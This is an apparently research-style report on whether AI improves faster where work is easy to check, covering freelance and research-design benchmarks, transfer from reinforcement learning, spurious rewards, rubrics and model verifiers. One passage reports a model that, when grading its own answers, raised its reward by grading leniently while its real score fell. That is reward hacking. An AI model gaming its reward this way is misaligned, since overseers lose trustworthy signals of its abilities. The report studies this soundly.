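The strongest evidence against a simple version of verifier's law comes from paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and product design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's, because no program can decide whether an animated advertisement, for example, would satisfy a client.

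In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

METR's doubling time gives a rate to compare this with. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about twelvefold in 13 months. With β = 1, the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length would also grow about twelvefold, raising a score of 2.5% to 24%. This is only a rough guide because the projects vary in length, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came close to 24% and Fable 5.2 scored well above it. This evidence suggests that AI has improved at human-graded freelance work about as fast as at automatically scored software work, if not faster.

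Some parts of the projects are still cheap to check. A program can detect many of the faults that were common in early agents' work, such as corrupted files, missing parts of the job and videos that were far too short. Better coding could also explain some of the gains, since agents can build games and generate 3D models by writing code. Human graders are expensive, but they can judge an animation as soon as it is finished, whereas the effect of a minimum-wage rise may take years to emerge. The Remote Labor Index therefore shows rapid progress on work that is not graded automatically, but it is not evidence of similar progress on work whose results are slow to appear or fundamentally disputed.

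### Research proposals in political science

Proposals for new research are closer to the disputed kind of work. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested how well 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, could propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model saw summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder and wrote 15 proposals. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which. They separately judged which study would answer its question more convincingly and which would teach more about something important.

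The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to propose simply comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which has the same weakness as a minimum-wage study with a poorly chosen neighbour. From January 2026, nearly all the leading models beat Snyder's published designs. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected, such as an election won by a few votes.

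The models improved much less at choosing questions, and graders mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable. However, the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a well-defined target, which would correspond to Majumdar's gap δ<sub>u</sub>.

No program can certify a study design, so the jump in 2026 is hard to attribute to automatic checks on designs. Designs may differ from questions in that experts broadly agree on what makes a design convincing. Textbooks, for example, explain why a close election is a better comparison than two arbitrary states. Agreement is the first of Wei's five conditions, and in this experiment it seems to have mattered more than speed or price.

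The contest was somewhat unfair to Snyder. A published paper has to use data the researcher could obtain, while a proposal can rely on records that turn out to be missing or unusable. Nobody carried out the studies the models proposed, and the models' advantage might shrink if someone tried.

### Questions with easy answers that models still miss

Verifier's law also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test with 544 questions that people find easy. At least one model had already got each question wrong before it was included. The answers are simple to mark, so developers could use questions like these for reinforcement learning.

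The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on all repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Faulty visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with text.

Few errors remain, and the law doesn't specify how soon progress should come, so the result doesn't refute it. The result does show that progress isn't equally fast on every task that is easy to check. Reasoning over more text may not help a model that has misread the picture. The same may be true of computer use, where agents also depend on reading the screen and remain poor at long tasks.

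### The same curve or a slower one

In June 2026 Toby Ord and Anthropic disagreed about whether less checkable skills follow the same curve as checkable ones. If a less checkable skill's time horizon is 40 times shorter than coding's but also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach coding's current level in about 19 months. The skill would always be about 19 months behind, so forecasters could predict its progress by adding a fixed delay to the coding trend.

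If the less checkable skill instead doubles every seven months, the gap keeps growing. In two years, the horizon for the checkable skill would increase about a hundredfold and the horizon for the less checkable one only about elevenfold, so a 40-fold gap would grow to nearly 400-fold. Extrapolating from coding would then become more misleading each year.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI's abilities are growing at a similar rate across domains or faster where work is easy to check. The Remote Labor Index suggests a shared rate. So does P-Zero's measure of AI's skill at choosing experiments, cited by Hall and Myers, which has doubled every three months since December 2025. But that measure concerns AI research, where many experiments produce a clear number within hours. Naam's comparison suggests a widening gap, though messy instructions and impossible tasks could explain part of it. METR's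 tests of judgement are closest to the skills in dispute, but so far they give only coarse ratings.

The curves may also change shape. Almost any skill can double quickly for a while if it is measured from a low enough starting point, and Fithian's results show that a tenfold increase can be easy or hard depending on where it begins. A fair comparison would therefore need to cover similar levels of difficulty for both skills, as well as the same months.

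### Other reasons for uneven progress

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that AI progress recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Work in both subjects is easy to check, but AI companies have also deliberately tried to improve their models in both. Programming tools earn a great deal of money, so companies might have concentrated on code even if it were hard to check.

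Epoch AI saw no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code without external tools. A program can score the results, but recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on writing code without tools. This suggests that an easy check has little effect on ability until developers use it in training. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

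The effects of commercial priority and easy checking are hard to separate. A company may invest in coding partly because code is easy to check, so it knows that training will work. Companies have also put great effort into mathematics, though there is little money in proving theorems. Easy checking is one plausible reason. Prestige is another, because a famous proof attracts attention.

Differences in training data might explain the pattern instead. The internet contains vast amounts of code and worked mathematics, but few records of an experienced scientist choosing between two experiments and explaining why. Such records could matter even if reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement, because a model that never succeeds at a task has no successes to reinforce. The persistent visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* also fit this explanation, since easy marking can't by itself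 make up for weak perception.

Alternatively, models may be getting better at everything. Larger models, better training text and more computing at the time of answering could all improve performance in coding, freelance work and study design together. This explanation fits the human-graded results better than verifier's law does, but it fits the timing of METR's trend less well. That trend sped up from about threefold to tenfold a year as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Developers also improved the software around their agents in the same period, so the timing isn't conclusive.

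Finally, progress may have been more even across domains than it looks, because people notice it mainly where it is easy to measure. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human researchers become more cost-effective than AI agents. One of its criteria for a good test problem is that "progress is cheap to verify", and METR warns that such criteria could make agents look more useful than they are.

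The cost of grading also limits how small an improvement researchers can detect. A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Suppose instead that researchers can grade only 20 AI-designed evaluations per model, and that half of them pass. The standard error would be about 11 percentage points, so a real improvement of ten points from one model to the next could easily go unnoticed. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. When results are this noisy, a lack of clear progress in judgement isn't good evidence that there has been none.

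### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test using existing methods would compare two qualities of the same piece of work, so that the subject, customers and underlying model are the same for both. For each code change, researchers would record whether it passes the tests and, separately, whether experienced maintainers find it clear and easy to extend. They would repeat this with every new model, using the same tasks and standards. If ease of checking drives progress, the pass rate should rise faster than the maintainers' ratings. METR's 2025 and 2026 studies contain the right kinds of data, but they used different tasks, so they can't show a trend.

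Even this comparison wouldn't completely rule out differences in training data as an explanation, because the internet may contain more working code than well-organised code. A developer could run a better experiment by choosing 40 kinds of office work that have no good automatic check, picking 20 at random, and building verifiers for those. It would then train one model with rewards from the new verifiers and ask human experts to grade its work on all 40, without telling them which 20 had verifiers.

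Because the tasks are selected at random, commercial value and the supply of data should be similar in the two groups. General improvements would raise performance in both, and the same experts would grade both, so progress would be equally easy to observe. Any reliable advantage for the 20 tasks with verifiers would therefore come from training on the checks. The main complication is that practice on those tasks might also improve the other 20, so the difference between the groups would understate the verifiers' effect. Training a second copy of the model without the new verifiers would show how much of the improvement had carried over.

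## How far training on checkable tasks improves other work

Transfer is improvement on kinds of task that the training didn't include. If a developer trains a model on a million maths problems and its policy memos improve as much as its maths, the high cost of checking memos matters little, because nobody needs to check them during training. If the memos don't improve at all, the training produces a narrow specialist, and the developer needs a separate reward for memos.

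Companies train leading models on many kinds of work at once, so those models' results can't show how much training on checkable tasks improves other work. Smaller experiments give clearer evidence if they change one thing at a time. Comparing a model trained by RLVR on maths with one trained by RLHF on conversation changes both the prompts and the source of the reward, so if the first model is worse at conversation, either difference could be the cause.

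### Separating the prompts from the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. Every run used the same optimizer, with 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came from either a verifier that had the known answer or a reward model that didn't.

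The table shows the results on four tests. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's answer above one from GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for length. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older version of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
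|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved MATH500 scores almost as much as maths training did, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% in both runs. Better formatting doesn't explain the gains, because before training the model reasoned correctly but lost the mark through formatting on only 1.8% of problems. Maths training with the verifier did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on recent AIME papers against 11.7% for chat training.

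Maths training improved conversation scores substantially, but the gain had nearly stopped by the end of training. Without any chat prompts, it raised AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 29.9, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard the share is 71%. The maths-trained model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval a third of the way through training, 29.7 at two-thirds and 29.9 at the end, while the chat-trained model rose from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third alone. Training on more checkable prompts doesn't seem to raise the score much further. General-Reasoner-4B, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3.

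Replacing the verifier with the reward model, with nothing else changed, raised AlpacaEval scores by 12.7 points when the prompts were web questions, but by only 4.4 points when they were maths problems. This may be because correct answers to a question about business can vary much more in clarity and usefulness than correct solutions to a contest problem.

Part of the rise from 4.3 probably came from learning to behave like an assistant. Before training, about a quarter of the model's Arena-Hard answers ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after maths training. Maths training may add very little to a model that can already hold a conversation. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests. Maths training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

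These are small models giving single replies, and no person graded the conversations. When the researchers replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the maths-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat-trained model's from 61.2 to 21.9. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but the size of the gap depends on the judge. The judges may also share some of the reward model's preferences, which would favour the chat-trained model. A reply that a judge rates highly may still give bad business advice, which would take months to discover.

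### Transfer between other kinds of work

*To Mix or To Merge* reports a similar experiment on five kinds of checkable work. Its starting model, also built on Qwen3-4B-Base, had already been trained on 14 million worked examples, so it had less to learn about presenting answers. In the table, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA graduate-level science, IFEval following precise instructions, and BFCL using software tools correctly.

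| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the examples | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 79.5 | 50.1 |
| Maths | 77.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
| Coding | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 78.7 | 50.6 |
| Science | 64.7 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 67.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 90.9 | 50.6 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
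| All five together | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 60.7 |

Training on maths, coding or science improved scores in the other two. Maths training raised the science score more than science training did, perhaps because the science questions need a lot of calculation. But tool use barely improved unless the training included it. The other four kinds of training contained no tool calls or exchanges over several turns, so the model could not practise either. Training on everything together gave the best tool-use score, though that run was also two and a half times as long.

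Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also found that only some domains benefit much from training on others, though the split was different. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 prompts from each of six domains. The models improved at maths, coding and science when trained on other domains. Substantial gains in logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables required training on the same kind of task.

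The clearest case is the zebra puzzle, in which clues such as "the person in the red house owns a cat" determine who lives where. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on maths by other teams scored 1.0% and 0.6% on these puzzles. A model of the same size scored 39.4% after training on all six domains. A program can check a zebra puzzle as easily as a sum, so ease of checking doesn't by itself make a skill transfer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training brings out skills the model had already learned from text, which contains far more maths and code than zebra puzzles. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of each was in the models' training text.

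Training on harder problems in one subject can hurt performance in another. In one study, keeping only the harder maths problems raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most optimistic of these studies. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on maths alone, and its score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 on LiveCodeBench and from 42.6 to 57.7 on GPQA. Its IFEval score barely changed, going from 69.2 to 70.0. Their main comparison was with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. That method also raised maths scores, but it cut IFEval to 42.3. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model wrote itself, and the team found that it changed the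 model's word choices much less. Part of what they call good generalization is therefore that reinforcement learning did not damage abilities the model already had.

The summary measure, which averages percentage gains over several tests, also makes transfer look more even than it was. About 87% of the combined gain on reasoning tests outside maths came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The base model may have scored so low because it failed to answer in the required form.

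*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 18 released models. On average, reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by 2.87 points in the domains each model trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. Because those models differed in many other ways, the team also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. Training on maths improved code and training on code improved maths, but neither did much for law, finance or medicine. Training on questions that require specialist knowledge improved both maths and code. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry: training on chat improved maths more fully than training on maths improved chat.

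Most of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Huan and colleagues started from a base model, which can gain general habits from almost any training, and compared the result with a method that does a lot of damage. Hu and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and so had made most of those easy gains. They also tested fields that depend more on knowledge and interpretation. Hu's results are probably more relevant than Huan's to a developer who wants to improve a finished assistant's legal work.

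Transfer can also go wrong in specific ways. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to call a tool to look up facts about axolotls. The maths-trained model made the right call but failed because, instead of stopping to wait, it imitated further steps of the exchange and repeated the call. That habit of continuing to work may still be useful on a maths problem.

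### Better answers or better formatting

Some apparent transfer comes from how the grading program extracts answers. A base model might end its response to a multiple-choice science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". After maths training, it might put the letter B in a marked box, because its training reward was based on the answer in the box. A program that checks only the box will mark the first response wrong and the second right, even though both answers are B.

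*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect by marking the same stored answers twice, once with publicly available programs and once with a program that accepts an answer in either place. It compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after maths training, on multiple-choice tests outside maths. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the more flexible one. A change of format accounted for 82% of the reported gain, or 77% when language models read the answers independently.

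The result doesn't extend to every model, since formatting accounted for only about 2% of the gain on one 32-billion-parameter pair. Lyu also used his own prompts and didn't re-mark the model developers' published results, so the 82% can't be used to correct other papers. It does mean that a large gain on an unfamiliar test needs closer checking, particularly for a small base model. Gains can also look bigger when the starting scores are too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official figures for the same models and found that many of the papers' scores were too low.

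### New ability or greater reliability

Transfer also depends on what training does to the model. If it only makes existing skills more reliable, other work will benefit where the model already had the skill and hardly at all where it didn't. Researchers have argued about this mainly through pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

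pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Training can make a model much more useful on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2% before training, then solve A on 90% of attempts and never solve B afterward. Its average pass@1 would rise from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve A and have a 99.4% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 would be nearly 100%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

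Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when given many attempts. This held in maths, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. The researchers concluded that the original model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did raise the limit.

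To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the working by hand. On the 2024 AIME problems that the original model rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution in five of six clear cases, though that is a very small sample. Wen and colleagues ran a much larger check, which favoured the trained model on AIME. The gap was widest on the 2025 paper, released after the original model's training data ended. They saw no gain on Minerva, which they attributed to its physics questions and free-form answers, because the training had used only maths problems with whole-number answers. The trained model therefore seems to have gained ability on AIME that did not transfer to Minerva.

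Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Cheng and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Liu and co-workers as showing that prolonged training can produce strategies that the original model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling, especially on tasks where it started out weak. Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. Long runs are hard to keep going. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which a programming score suddenly collapsed. The developers recovered by resetting the optimizer and the reference copy that limits how far the model drifts.

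The effect of training also depends on model size and the type of task. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did. On zebra puzzles, training let models of both sizes solve a wider range of problems.

It is hard to show that reinforcement learning has taught a model a new skill, because nobody knows exactly what was in the model's earlier training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then enabled the model to solve new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts. The model had learned to compress several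 simple steps into one. They saw the same thing when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that the original rarely produced in 1,024.

The gains from reinforcement learning still depend on which methods a model has already learned. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that first learned to solve artificial problems by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning, a model that knew only one method mastered the problems suited to that method but made essentially no progress on the rest, while the model that knew both became nearly perfect.

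On easy problems, training may not lead a model to solutions it couldn't already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got right only after training. Even the original model solved all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts at each.

Training can therefore add new methods, at least ones that a model can assemble from steps it already knows. The weaker claim that training can't supply the steps themselves may still be true. In November 2026, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) still described the question of whether training adds anything new as an ongoing debate.

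Whether training teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable matters less for work that is hard to check. A high pass@256 is useful in Lean, where a computer can test 256 attempted proofs and keep one that works. Doing the same with 256 policy memos is impractical because someone would have to read and judge them all. A governor would get little use from a model that writes one good memo in 256 attempts, but training that raised its success rate to nine in ten would make it valuable, even if the model learned nothing new. Reliability gains are most valuable where checking is hardest, provided that they transfer there from checkable tasks.

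### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain is surprising because random rewards are as likely to discourage a good answer as to reinforce it, so training should not improve the model. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems.

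Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on each update. The limit means that random updates don't quite cancel out, and habits that were already common become more common. One such habit was reasoning by writing computer code without running it, which happened to be a good way for this model to solve maths problems. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a fresh set of problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards helped the Qwen model on MATH-500 but eventually made a Llama model worse.

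*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math developers acknowledge possible contamination in their report, but also argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has settled how much each contributes.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further and replaces the maths problems with strings of random tokens. The outcome of training with random rewards depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction alone can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The paper proposes using random rewards to test how much a model can already do before anyone pays for real checks.

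These results weaken any claim that rests on one model family and an old test. Yin, Huan, Cheng, Wen and their colleagues all relied mainly on Qwen models. A rise in MATH500 scores after training on chat might mean that the chat training taught mathematical reasoning, or that almost any training would have brought out ability Qwen already had. The gain came quickly, which fits the second explanation. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 chat prompts and a quarter of the training produced 4.8 of the eventual 7.6 points. A run with random rewards would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but none of their main runs used them.

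Their Llama results are the best available substitute. On that model, maths training raised MATH500 from 43.6 to 46.8 and chat training raised it to 47.2. On 500 problems, gains of that size are only slightly larger than chance variation. The difference in conversation was much larger, with Arena-Hard scores of 27.2 after maths training and 45.9 after chat training. The evidence that good conversation needs its own reward is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that practising conversation teaches a model maths.

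## Ways to make expensive work cheaper to check

Good conversation seems to need its own reward signal, so medical advice and policy memos probably do too. Developers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to check such work. Most of their methods use expert effort once, to create a list of criteria, a reference answer or a simulated office that a machine can then reuse thousands of times.

### Rubrics and checklists

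To turn a rubric into a reward, an expert or a language model writes criteria for one particular question and gives each a weight. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight:

r = Σ w<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion j, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula in medicine and science. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

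One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount). The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm.

The table applies a simplified version of the rubric to two invented replies. Reply A calculates the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Reply B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no working.

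| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidity is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The dangerous reply gets the higher reward. The original rubric also has a criterion for mentioning the risks of overcorrection, and such warnings had a weight of 0.9 in training. Adding this criterion changes the rewards to 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, so a single criterion can decide which reply training favours.

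Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out all the criteria of this type did not change the trained model's average score of 37.2%. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter most. An average score could also hide a few dangerous replies. Their best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten, instead of adding up fixed weights.

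With that method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions, using rubrics that GPT-4o had written from reference answers. Its HealthBench score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than after training on a judge's score out of ten, given without a rubric. A similar run in science produced a relative gain of 7% on GPQA. The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA has an answer key. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and the same judge model scored the answers in training and in the test.

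Another experiment, on HealthBench's own conversations, helps to show where the gain came from. A model trained on marks from a judge with no rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave only 32.0%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the knowledge in the reference answers, which somebody still has to supply. Physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, so a model can apparently write the criteria in physicians' place if it has a good answer to work from.

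Rubrics can also supplement an exact check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes maths rubrics that penalise faulty steps on the way to a correct answer, which a check of the final answer alone would miss. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at a 2026 conference, reports that rubrics updated during training worked better than fixed ones written by people. The updates come from comparing the model's own answers, so they can cover faults that appeared only after training began.

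#### Testing a checklist against exact rules

A model judge's errors are hard to count when no exact check exists. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using instructions that a program can also check, such as a request for an answer that has three bullet points, names Paris and avoids the word "travel". In its method, Soft-RLVR, a model turns the request into a checklist, a judge marks each item, and the reward is the share of items met, so an answer that meets two of these three conditions gets 2/3.

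Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 73.9 to 85.0. Training with the exact rules raised it to 88.9, so the checklist produced about three-quarters of that gain without the rules.

Splitting up the judgement helped because the judge was poor at assessing whole answers. The smaller of the two main judges accepted only 48% of correct answers when it assessed them whole. When it assessed one requirement at a time, it recognised 87% of the requirements that the answers had met, but it still passed 28% of those they had missed.

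If the judge's errors on different items are independent, averaging K items reduces the variance of the reward to at most 1/(4K), so longer checklists give steadier rewards. Averaging does not correct a judge's tendency to be lenient. It also gives partial credit to answers that fail some items, which may be reasonable when an answer leaves out a bullet point but not when it recommends a lethal dose.

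The quality of both the judge and the checklists mattered. With the same judge, the model scored 82.4 after 200 training steps using checklists from DeepSeek's R1, and 75.1 using checklists that the untrained model had written for itself. When the untrained model acted as judge for R1's checklists, training produced no gain.

Results were worse when the model being trained also graded its own answers. It could earn more reward by following instructions better or by grading more leniently. Within 400 steps, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1, while the marks it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by also training the model on items with known verdicts and penalising it for approving items in answers that had failed overall. With these changes, the score rose only about 3 points, to 77.0, though these runs were shorter than the ones with a separate judge.

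### Comparing free-form answers with a reference

Experts have already written short correct answers to many questions, but a rule-based program can't always recognise the same answer when it is worded differently. If the reference answer is "the landlord must return the deposit", a program that compares text will reject "the tenant gets the deposit back". A model verifier, which is a language model that checks whether the two answers agree, can accept it.

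*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on 750 responses to maths problems with awkward answer formats. The last column below shows the share of the training signal that survives, calculated with the earlier formula as the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
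| Strictest rule-based program | 10.1% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Best rule-based program | 68.4% | 0.0% | 68.4% |
| Model verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 43.2% |
| Reward model, lenient threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3% |

The best rule-based program beat the model verifier on both measures, so replacing rules with a model doesn't necessarily improve checking. But maths suits rules better than any other subject, and nobody could write such a program for legal answers.

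Tao and colleagues combined the two kinds of check. A program puts each answer in a high or low band of rewards, and a reward model ranks the answers within each band, so the model being trained can learn something even when every answer in a group fails the program's check. On two tests with hard-to-compare answers, the combined method scored 66.3, against 57.1 for training on the program alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. A model judge marked those tests, so its errors affect all three scores.

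Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, applied model verifiers to a wider range of subjects. They found that large language models agree closely with people about whether an answer is correct when the models have a reference answer. Their 7-billion-parameter verifier gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A model of the same size trained with it outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times larger, by 8.6%. The larger model was a general assistant without this training, so the comparison shows the value of practice in these subjects more than the quality of the verifier.

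#### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A developer can also compute the reward without a verifier, using the probabilities of the model being trained. In VeriFree, a method by Zhou and colleagues, the model reasons about a question and answers it as usual. The training program then replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and uses the probability the model assigns to it, given that reasoning, as the reward.

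The justification is short. Let x be the question, z the model's reasoning, y its answer and y* the reference answer. Suppose only y* counts as correct. The average reward for the reasoning z, over all the answers that the model might give next, is

Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

where π is the probability that the model assigns, and 1[y = y*] is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. All the terms except one are zero, so the sum is just the probability of the reference answer.

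Suppose the answer to a sum is 6, and the model would write "6" 80% of the time after sound reasoning and 10% of the time after muddled reasoning. An ordinary verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which answer the model writes, while VeriFree always gives 0.8 for the sound reasoning and 0.1 for the muddled reasoning. The average rewards are the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness in the final answer, so each attempt is more informative. The calculation takes one extra pass through the model and doesn't require a second model in memory.

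VeriFree raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, from 59.8 to 67.2. Training with a model verifier raised it to 65.9, and the two methods were about equal on smaller models. Scores also rose in less mathematical subjects such as law, which went from 31.4 to a still low 37.3.

The method works best with very short answers, and Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answer had fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a longer answer is the product of many token probabilities, so one unexpected synonym can make it tiny. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

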